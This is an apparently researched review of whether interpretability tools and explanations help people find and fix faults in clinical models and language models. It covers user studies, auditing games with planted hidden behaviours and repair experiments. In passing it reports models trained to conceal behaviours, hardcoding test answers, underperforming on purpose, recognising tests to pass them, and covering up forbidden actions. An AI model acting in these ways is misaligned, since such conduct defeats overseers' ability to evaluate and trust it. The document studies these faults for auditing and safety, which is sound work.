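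Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, asked 42 professionals to look for errors in an additive model that predicted hourly bicycle rentals. The researchers had trained the model on too little data, so some of its curves were implausible, including one on which strong wind increased demand. Participants knew the model was imperfect and practised on 16 cases with the true answers. Afterwards, their own predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model. When asked which part of a curve was badly wrong, they chose correctly 33% of the time, while guessing among the six options would have given 17%.

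This limits the earlier result, because people who know to look for faults can find some of them. But they still missed two out of three, even though the model covered a familiar subject, cycling in the wind. The experiment also had no group that worked without seeing the model, so some of the improvement may have come from the practice cases or from common sense about bicycles.

### Explanations added to models that nobody can read

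Most experiments in medicine have tested explanations added afterwards, and their results can't be applied directly to readable formulas. The largest, from 2023, was led by Sarah Jabbour at the University of Michigan. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants used written case descriptions and chest X-rays to diagnose patients who had acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, 226 saw explanations alongside the AI's predictions and 231 saw only the predictions. The explanations were heatmaps, coloured overlays marking the parts of the X-ray that most affected the prediction.

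Some of the models were deliberately faulty. One predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted signs of low bone density, which are unrelated to pneumonia. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, report that diagnostic accuracy was 73% without AI and describe how the faulty models affected it.

| AI model | Change without explanation | Change with explanation |
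|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.9 points higher | 4.4 points higher |
| Deliberately biased | 11.3 points lower | 9.1 points lower |

The last figure comes from The Hospitalist. The explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased models, even though Jabbour's team had expected the irrelevant heatmaps to be obvious. A heatmap shows only which parts of an image a model relies on. Rudin describes an image model whose heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same. No clinician in the Michigan study read the rule "predict pneumonia if the patient is 80 or over", so the result is evidence against heatmaps but does not show whether a readable rule would have helped.

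*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut that nobody has warned the user about. For example, a model that estimates age from hand X-rays might learn to recognise a hospital's label instead of the bones. In the user study, 200 people judged models that identified dog breeds. The team warned some of them about possible shortcuts, then asked everyone how strongly they would recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

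| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts, such as stripes | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The team concluded that without a warning, no explanation led people to reject a faulty model, and that with a warning, only concept scores did. But even without a warning, people shown heatmaps or concept scores gave the faulty model a median rating one point below the sound one, so they had some doubts, though not enough to reject it. In separate tests without participants, heatmaps also highlighted the suspect label in models that did not rely on it, so an engineer who trusted them would raise false alarms.

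*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, also from 2022, argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts after all. It proposes a measure of how much information an explanation contains about a shortcut. A user could still overlook that information, as the apartment experiments show.

More recent work mostly supports these findings. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) still cites Jabbour's result as evidence that standard explanations don't prevent harm from biased models. It adds that in another 2026 study, training in how AI works did not stop people from relying on it too much. Explanations may add little even when the AI is good. *Which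 explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy in reading brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. Their accuracy was 88.5% when heatmaps were added, but the further gain was not statistically significant.

The effect depends on the user and the format. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study in which radiologists did better with explanations of the features in a particular image than with comparisons to typical examples. It cites another in which less experienced clinicians benefited from explanations and experts did not. But *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* describes skin diagnosis experiments in which explanations made members of the public more likely to accept AI advice uncritically, while experienced doctors resisted wrong advice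 better. Explanations may influence less experienced people more, both when they help and when they mislead.

Accurate information about a model can hide its fault. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam, the American test for lawyers, and everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, slightly less often than a model that predicted everyone would pass. They showed the discriminatory model's predictions to 83 people. Some saw little else about the model, while others also saw its accuracy, charts of each candidate's grades and profiles of similar candidates. People who saw all of this agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, while the rest agreed 69.5% of the time. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people raised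 concerns about race or gender, a higher share than in either other group.

Nobody in any group worked out the rule, although it fits in one sentence. The researchers never showed them that sentence. If they had, most readers would probably have noticed the fault. The experiment shows that a large amount of true information about a model is a poor substitute for the rule itself.

### Whether readers catch only what surprises them

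These results may be mixed because readers catch a term that contradicts what they already believe and accept one that agrees with it. The asthma rule stood out because people knew that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. Kidney specialists accepted the race multiplier because many believed that Black people had more muscle. If this is right, making a model readable helps least with mistakes that a whole profession shares.

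The best support is that medical students objected to race terms their teachers had long accepted, even though both groups read the same formulas. But the students were also less committed to the old equations, and belief may not have been the main reason they objected.

Experiments offer some indirect support. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, several clinicians complained that the variables in the AI's explanations made no physiological sense. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) found that people preferred explanations that matched their existing beliefs, such as the belief that income matters for a loan. These results show that people's beliefs affect which explanations they like, but they don't show that beliefs affect which faults people find.

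Other evidence suggests that a contradiction is often not enough to prompt a correction. People who priced the three-bathroom apartment without a model gave it a lower value than people who had one, so the model's price conflicted with ordinary judgment. Yet those who could see the $350,000 weight corrected the price least. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes participants who misread one explanation of a model and then disregarded others that didn't fit their reading. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) found no strong evidence that mixed explanations strengthened people's existing opinions, but most participants kept their first answer whatever explanation they saw.

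The Michigan study fits either view. The heatmaps contradicted what clinicians know about pneumonia, which should have alerted them, but the prediction that an 80-year-old had pneumonia was believable.

A more plausible version of the hypothesis is that a contradiction helps only if the reader notices the term, has a firm belief about it, and blames the model for the conflict. Even then, a surprising term may be correct or harmless. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model of deaths in intensive care that relied heavily on whether a priest had visited. Families call priests when a patient is dying, so the visit does predict death, even though the term looks absurd. The term would mislead doctors only in a hospital with different customs.

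Researchers could test the hypothesis by asking readers in advance whether each input should raise or lower the risk, and how sure they are. They would then plant faults of equal size in a readable model, some that agree with a reader's answers and some that contradict them, and ask the reader to find the faults. If readers found both kinds equally often, the hypothesis would be wrong. The model should also contain correct terms that surprise people, because a reader who rejects everything unfamiliar would otherwise get a perfect score. None of the experiments above did this, so the hypothesis rests mainly on a few well-known cases, where it is easy to decide after the fact what the readers must have believed.

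## Whether interpretability tools help auditors find faults in language models

The people in those experiments could read parts of the model, such as a weight for each bathroom or a curve for wind speed. A large language model has no such readable parts, even when its weights are public. If training has produced a criterion that favours agreeing with users or favours one country, an auditor can't look it up. Researchers have therefore built tools that translate a model's internal activity into something people can read, and since 2025 they have tested whether these tools help auditors find more faults.

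### Why the weights do not show the criteria

A language model turns each word, or part of a word, into a long list of numbers and passes the list through dozens of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by weights and combines the results, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next word. The numbers in between are called *activations*. Most of the arithmetic is no harder than the kidney equation's, but there is far more of it, and none of it is labeled the way the equation's multiplier of 1.159 was labeled "if Black".

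One way to supply labels is to find out what activates each neuron, a unit that outputs one of these numbers. Amodei recounts that this worked for some neurons in image models, including one that detected cars, but that most neurons in language models responded to a mix of unrelated words and concepts. His explanation is *superposition*, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several of them. Suppose a model has two neurons, and (1, 0) stands for kidneys, (0, 1) for lawsuits and (0.7, 0.7) for poetry. Someone who sees 0.7 on both neurons can't tell a poem from a passing mention of a lawsuit about kidneys. This overlap seldom causes the model to make errors, because kidneys and lawsuits seldom come up together, but a person who studies only the first neuron finds that it responds to both kidneys and poetry.

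*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Its preliminary checks of the model Qwen3-32B counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. Roughly 90% of these sides had one main function, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. A 2023 project had interpreted about 1.7% of the neurons in an older model. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also presents neurons as predictable and possible to describe concisely. The work is contested, as the title of The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* indicates, and Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis.

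Even if the hypothesis is right, describing every neuron would not be enough to identify the model's criteria, because an auditor also needs to know how the neurons combine to favour one answer over another. Liver specialists knew exactly what each of MELD's three blood tests measured, and the formula still put women at a disadvantage for two decades.

### What the tools produce

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, simpler model that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few patterns from a very long list:

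activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern across many neurons, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature in the text being analyzed. Training pushes almost all the f's to zero. An AI system labels each feature by looking at passages where it is strong, so the auditor gets a short list of labels with strengths. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, including one for "genres of music that express discontent", and that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

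An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary sentences.

A *natural-language autoencoder* describes a model's activations without being given a question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds one from two copies of the model under study. One copy writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. It does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, though the team found that the descriptions became more informative during training.

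These three tools only read activations, whereas *steering* changes them. To steer a model, researchers record its activations for two contrasting texts, such as an honest answer and a dishonest one, and take the difference. They then add or subtract this difference from the model's activations while it writes. All four are white-box tools, because they need access to the model's internals.

### Amodei's goal and Nanda's doubts

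Amodei's April 2025 essay set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also wrote that he would bet strongly on having tools within five to ten years that could reliably diagnose even very advanced AI. His main reason for looking inside a model, instead of only testing it, is that auditors are partly looking for deceit, and a deceptive model's behaviour is poor evidence of whether it is deceptive. He compares testing a model for deceit to asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

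Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was becoming less hopeful in the same year. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in September 2025 for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, summarises Nanda's view that the most ambitious vision for the field is "probably dead". Nanda saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

His team explained its change of direction that December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), writing that progress towards fully reverse-engineering models had disappointed them. Sparse autoencoders' reconstructions still differ noticeably from the real activations, and the gap shows no sign of closing. Models also partly compensate when researchers disable a component, which makes it hard to tell what the component did. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse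 autoencoders and had predicted that classifiers built from the autoencoders' features would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

The team decided to judge every method by whether it solves a task with a checkable answer, and to try the simplest methods first. It did not call for the ambitious work to stop, and it still considered sparse autoencoders good for finding things nobody had thought to look for.

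Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards Nanda's approach. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to aim mainly to understand fully how models work, and now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons, unlike Nanda's, are that models have carried out cyberattacks on real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that Anthropic needs to know why.

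### Games with a planted fault

In an *auditing game*, researchers train a fault into a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and his colleagues gave four teams different levels of access to a model trained to pursue a hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Amodei, describing what is evidently the same exercise, adds that some of the teams made productive use of interpretability tools. This shows that the tools can contribute to a successful audit, but not how much they contributed, because there were only four teams and they differed in access and presumably in skill.

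In another game, led by Jordan Taylor, investigators with only black-box access could not identify models that underperformed on purpose. Games with human teams are also hard to repeat, since a team that has learned the answer can't play again.

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI investigator that starts afresh each time. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong, subtly preferring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or praising everything Anthropic researchers show it while treating other people normally. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents that described it. They also trained every model not to admit to its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. These combinations produced 56 models.

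The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was correct. The team ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools, for 896 runs per set.

| Added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
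| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper was another AI model that wrote many varied prompts, ran them and returned the results. The black-box techniques depended almost entirely on this helper and were useless when the investigator had to write the prompts itself.

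The benchmark's five white-box tools, which did not include natural-language autoencoders, helped only with some models. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker concealment training, the investigator's average success rate was 46.9% with a white-box tool and 40.2% with chat alone. On models that had learned from conversations, it was about 34% with or without a white-box tool. With the stronger concealment training, white-box tools lowered the investigator's success rate by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained ones. Activation oracles were among the best white-box tools, while sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall.

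The black-box tools came with a helper that tailored its prompts, while most of the tools that read activations used 50 generic prompts. The comparison therefore partly reflects how well developed the tools were, and it does not show that a model's internals contain less useful information than its outputs. The best black-box tool also suited some of the targets unusually well. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to reproduce their contents when asked to continue a document, and on these models the tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs. Its advantage was modest on models trained on conversations and mostly disappeared under the stronger concealment training.

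### When the evidence does not become a hypothesis

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without improving the investigator's guesses. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, which were a relevant clue, but the investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never checked for hardcoded answers.

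The investigator failed to make use of black-box evidence in the same way. One model became increasingly peppy as a conversation went on, and the testing program's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. Like the kidney specialists with their race multiplier, it had the relevant fact and did not recognise the fault.

Some tools also led the investigator away from faults it would otherwise have found. Models steered towards honesty often made false confessions of misbehaviour, which the investigator pursued. In runs where it read the testing program's summaries, the investigator questioned the model roughly a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. It barely used some other tools, and never tried plain text continuation in two thirds of the runs where that was available.

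Tools sometimes helped the investigator find a planted behaviour. One such behaviour was scepticism about laws to regulate AI, which appeared only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. In one version of the model with this behaviour, the investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features about AI governance led the investigator to ask about policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with either of two black-box tools. No white-box tool helped with the model that praised Anthropic researchers. The investigator found that behaviour by having the model write the user's side of the conversation, because the invented users kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic.

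The investigator was a small model by current standards. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable investigators to depend less on how a tool is set up. A better investigator might therefore get more from the white-box tools, but it might also find more through conversation alone.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested the tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran models on thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, and had an AI investigator pick out unexpected responses and look for the cause by editing the prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma model was explaining code that multiplies a random fraction by 10, drops the decimals and adds 2. The result can be anything from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. The code called its two numbers "max" and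 "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the names had caused it.

The team also tested whether interpretability tools could help predict such a result. A second AI system, the predictor, read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. In some cases it could also consult a tool up to five times. The table gives the predictor's AUC on 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma (0.5 is no better than chance).

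| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model, and it held after another AI system, Claude Fable 5, searched overnight for better prompts and settings. Karvonen led the work that introduced activation oracles, and the other three authors helped create natural-language autoencoders, so all four had good reason to hope for a better result.

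The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that affected it, but almost never connected the two. The team found the cause stated in the natural-language autoencoder's output for 3 (0.6%) of the 479 edits that changed Gemma's behaviour. Vaguer clues were common, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could infer from the conversation.

The clues could also mislead. In one conversation, a user asked what goals people set on Twitch, a video streaming site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not asked about. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, which was reasonable because xqc is one. Given these descriptions, the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference.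 Without them, it had leaned towards the right answer, that the change would matter.

In another case, the descriptions helped because they omitted a relevant distinction. Gemma had recommended a program for building a chatbot that can't generate text at all. The proposed edit added a reminder that the chatbot must reply in natural language. None of the descriptions mentioned the difference between programs that can generate text and programs that can't, so the predictor correctly predicted that the reminder would have no effect.

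Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge limits to their test. They excluded steering and other interventions because changing a model's internals is close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to guess. They also kept only behaviours with a clear cause in the prompt. Anyone who can run the model can investigate these without an interpretability tool by editing the prompt and seeing what happens, just as anyone could change the patient's race in the heart surgeons' online calculator. A full investigation this way costs one or two dollars. The result matters as a warning about harder cases, where auditors have no such check and would have to trust the tool.

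### What developers have found before release

Developers have encountered those harder cases in their own audits. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found that the rate had fallen to 0%. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Lindsey's team found a steering direction associated with recognising a test and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%.

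This is probably the best evidence for white-box tools, because a white-box test revealed that the ordinary black-box test had failed. The white-box test didn't require a full understanding of the model. The steering direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. However, the 8% is hard to interpret, because steering can create misbehaviour as well as uncover it. In AuditBench, steering towards honesty made models report faults they did not have, and Nanda and colleagues name side effects as a core difficulty with this kind of work. But the true rate could also be higher, because the steering only partly suppressed the model's recognition of tests.

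Anthropic used natural-language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in text, in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that, according to these descriptions, the activations sometimes represented the conversation as a test when nothing the model wrote mentioned one. The team corroborated its findings with other methods. In one case study, the tool also helped explain why a model answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions led the team to training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses.

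Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the tool was needed to think of these explanations. They described four of the case studies to two older Claude models, without giving the causes, and asked for five guesses. Both models named the published cause within their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. If the tool wasn't needed to think of the explanations, its main use was to show which plausible one was correct. Their own experiment tested a similar skill and found no benefit. They also note that developers mostly hedge in their safety reports about how far to trust such findings.

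Monitoring for a known kind of fault looks more promising than searching for an unknown one. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well instead of doing the task. The company built probes, simple classifiers run on the model's activations, to detect the signal while the model is working. Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it has an interest in the result. Building such a probe also requires that someone has recognised the fault and collected examples of it, just as hospitals could search their software for race terms only after someone had listed them.

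### How far planted faults resemble natural ones

The same kinds of tools helped in auditing games but not with Gemma's mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this is because training a model narrowly on one behaviour leaves traces unrelated to the conversation. When researchers train a model to keep a particular word secret, for example, an auditor can look at which concepts are active as the model begins its reply and pick out any that appear nowhere in the conversation. Gemma's mistake about the code left no such trace, because "max" and "min" were in the prompt and the model was bound to represent them. The fault was in how it used them, just as a fault in MELD was in how it used creatinine, a legitimate input.

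By this reasoning, auditing games make white-box tools look better than they are. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' most encouraging benchmark result, investigators with natural-language autoencoders outperformed those without, but here too researchers had deliberately misaligned the model. Planted faults may also be unusually hard to find in conversation, because researchers train the models not to admit to them, which would make black-box tools look worse than they are.

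Gemma's mistakes are also an imperfect substitute for the faults that worry AI safety researchers, because they were responses to specific details in individual prompts. A lasting disposition, such as loyalty to one government, would affect many conversations that gave the model no reason to show it, so it might stand out in the activations as a planted fault does. But Sheshadri and colleagues point out that a disposition that emerged from ordinary training could be spread more diffusely through the model, in which case it might not stand out. To find out, researchers would need a naturally occurring disposition whose nature they had already established by other means.

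Auditing games also don't measure false alarms. All 56 AuditBench models had a planted behaviour, and the investigator got ten guesses at what it was. A developer who audits a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find. If the model is sound, all ten guesses would be wrong, and the developer would have to check each one.

The relative usefulness of the two kinds of tool may change as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models write down less of what they are doing, auditors who rely on that writing will miss more, and white-box tools will be more useful, provided they work on models that reveal little. The closest examples in AuditBench are the models that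 learned their behaviour from conversations and had the stronger concealment training. On those models, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

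## Whether a located fault in a language model can be repaired

Someone who finds a bad term in a clinical formula can delete it, and an expert can redraw a suspicious curve in an additive model. Auditors who find a fault in a language model usually have no single term to change, because each answer depends on billions of weights. They can alter the model's activations while it runs or train it further. Either approach can leave the fault in place or cause new ones.

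### A triage model that missed hazards

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can use information found inside a model to correct its answers. They gave language models 400 messages about patients and asked whether each contained a hazard that needed action, such as an allergic reaction or a dangerous combination of drugs. A doctor wrote half of the messages for the study, and the rest were real messages from Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three doctors judged that 144 of the 400 contained a hazard.

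Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, flagged 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and raised false alarms on 16% of the harmless messages. Basu and colleagues then trained a probe on the model's activations, which distinguished hazards from harmless messages with an AUC of 0.98. The probe classified about 96% of the messages correctly. Even if all of its roughly 15 errors were missed hazards, it caught about 129 of the 144 (90%). They conclude that the model had nearly all the information it needed and failed to act on it.

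The real gap is probably smaller, because the team counted a hazard as flagged only if the reply contained certain phrases, such as "call your doctor". A reply that advised contacting the patient's healthcare provider counted as a miss. With a better list of phrases, the model's score rose from 45% to 73%, so about half of the 79 "missed" hazards had been flagged.

The probe's task may also have been easy because writing style helped separate hazards from harmless messages. The doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless messages were real. A classifier that labelled every message in the doctor's style a hazard would catch 92% of hazards and have an AUC of about 0.83. The probe's AUC was already 0.96 at the earliest layer, before the model had done much processing, which suggests that the probe relied heavily on wording.

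### Four attempts to correct the answers

The team tried four ways of correcting the missed hazards. One used a different model, Steerling-8B, whose developers had built in a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts. The layer gives each concept a strength between 0 and 1, which anyone can overwrite. For each message, the team overwrote the strengths of the 20 concepts most associated with the message's type of hazard.

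For Qwen, the team trained a sparse autoencoder and found 3,695 features that differed between hazards and harmless messages. The team then held the top 20 features at their average level in cases where the model had caught a hazard.

The remaining two methods, activation patching and truthfulness separator vector (TSV) steering, were almost identical forms of steering. In both, the model's activations, h, became:

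h′ = h + α × d

Here d is the average activation for hazards the model had caught minus the average for hazards it had missed, scaled to a length of 1, and α is the strength of the change. TSV steering differed mainly in that it made this change one layer later.

| Method | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
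| Random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 (8%) | 6 of 65 (9%) |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| TSV steering, strength 1 | 5 of 79 (6%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| TSV steering, strength 10 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

Changing the hazard concepts in Steerling worked no better than changing random ones. Its developers had designed the concept layer to be readable, but 99.92% of the concept strengths were below 0.01. The answers evidently depended mostly on information that bypassed the layer, so reading the concepts would have revealed little about how the model produced its answers.

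The best method, TSV steering at strength 10, raised the number of hazards flagged from 65 to 80 (56% of all hazards) but left three quarters of the original misses uncorrected. The team ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at that strength. At strength 5, a random direction corrected 3 misses but caused 9 new ones, while TSV steering produced a net gain of 10, so the direction probably mattered. These counts exclude any harmless messages that steering caused the model to flag.

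The autoencoder's failure is weak evidence about autoencoders in general. The team trained it on only 62,662 tokens (words or parts of words), all from the same 400 messages. On average 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active at once, so its activations were hardly sparse.

A probe can be useful even if nobody can repair the model. Basu and colleagues suggest running one alongside the model to flag cases for a person to review.

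### Why finding a fault may not help to fix it

The pattern in a model's activations that reveals a fault may not be the one that controls it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) studied how four models with 1 to 9 billion weights respond to questions about things that don't exist. One direction in the activations separated fake names from real ones perfectly, but steering along it barely changed the models' behaviour and, if anything, made them fabricate more. Steering along a different direction, associated with refusing to answer, did change their behaviour, but that direction was weak at detecting fake names. The two directions were nearly perpendicular (cosine 0.12 to 0.20, or about 80 degrees apart), so steering along one hardly moves the activations along the other.

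In other cases the repair is simple and doesn't require looking inside the model. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) asked a very small model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. A probe on its activations had an AUC of 0.96, which looks like another case of hidden knowledge.

However, most of that information had reached the model's output. The model answered "yes" whenever it scored "yes" higher than "no" as its next word. The gap between the two scores tended to be larger for valid conclusions (an AUC of 0.89), but "yes" scored higher on all 1,200 problems, so the model always answered "yes". Villuri and colleagues then required "yes" to lead by a minimum margin, which they chose using other problems, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Showing the model four worked examples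 raised accuracy about as much.

The fault was in the threshold, as it can be with a clinical formula. This repair suits yes-or-no questions, so it would not transfer directly to Basu and colleagues' task, in which the models wrote free text.

### Removing race from a decision

Internal edits have worked better against bias in simulated hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real résumés, with names changed to suggest different races or genders, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. In a simple version of the task, four open models recommended interviews for Black and white candidates at rates that differed by less than 2 percentage points.

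The differences grew when the researchers made the task more realistic, for example by adding a company's name and a description of its culture. Across the open and commercial models tested, interview rates were consistently higher for Black candidates than for white ones and for women than for men, by up to 12 percentage points. Race and gender never appeared in the models' explanations for their decisions.

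To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks compared a model's average activations for texts about Black and white people, and used the difference to define a race direction, u. They then changed every activation, v, as follows:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

The product v·u measures how far an activation points along the race direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If one group averaged 3 and the other 1, the edit would set every candidate's value to 2. The researchers did the same for gender, and applied both edits at every layer and every word.

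The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most tests and less than 2.5 points in all. It also worked on résumés that had no names but mentioned a historically Black college, although the researchers had found the direction using names. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points in three models and by 3.7 points in the fourth. The task was simpler than real hiring, with no detailed job descriptions and only two racial categories. The researchers edited only the open models, because outsiders can't access the activations of commercial ones.

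Results in medicine were less encouraging. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used sparse autoencoders on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They found a feature that was stronger in hospital notes about Black patients, even though only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. It responded to "African American", but also to cocaine, prison and gunshot wounds. When they strengthened it, the share of patients whom the smaller model classified as at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points. The model's written explanations never cited race, so the autoencoder revealed an association that readers of those explanations would have missed.

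Removing the feature helped in an artificial task. When asked to invent a patient with cocaine abuse, the smaller model made the patient Black 88% of the time. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and removing the feature reduced it to 46%.

Ahsan and Wallace then gave the models clinical cases that differed only in the patient's stated race, and asked about diagnoses or pain treatment. Removing all the race-related features they could find changed the models' preference for "yes" over "no" by 0.01% to 2.9%. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap between Black and white patients in four of five tests, and overcorrected in the fifth.

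Instructions therefore worked better than internal edits in the clinical tests but worse in hiring. The editing methods differ enough to explain this. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer, using the whole average difference between the groups, while Ahsan and Wallace removed seven to nine features, in one layer for their main results. Ahsan and Wallace also suspect that models mix race with clinical concepts when reading realistic notes. If so, a more thorough edit might remove information that doctors need.

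Bias may also be easier to repair than missed hazards, because an editor can remove bias just by stopping a fact from affecting the answer. To catch more hazards, the editor has to make the model use a fact it currently ignores, and use it correctly in each case.

### Repair by retraining

Developers can also train a faulty model further, which changes its weights permanently. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied copies of GPT-4o trained to write insecure code. These copies also gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The team found a feature in the activations that was linked to toxic characters, and suppressing it reduced the harmful answers.

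Ordinary retraining also worked, and it did not require knowing about the feature. After 120 examples of secure code, the model gave harmful answers 0.1% of the time. The feature was more useful as an early warning, because it became noticeably stronger when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while tests of the model's behaviour still showed no problem.

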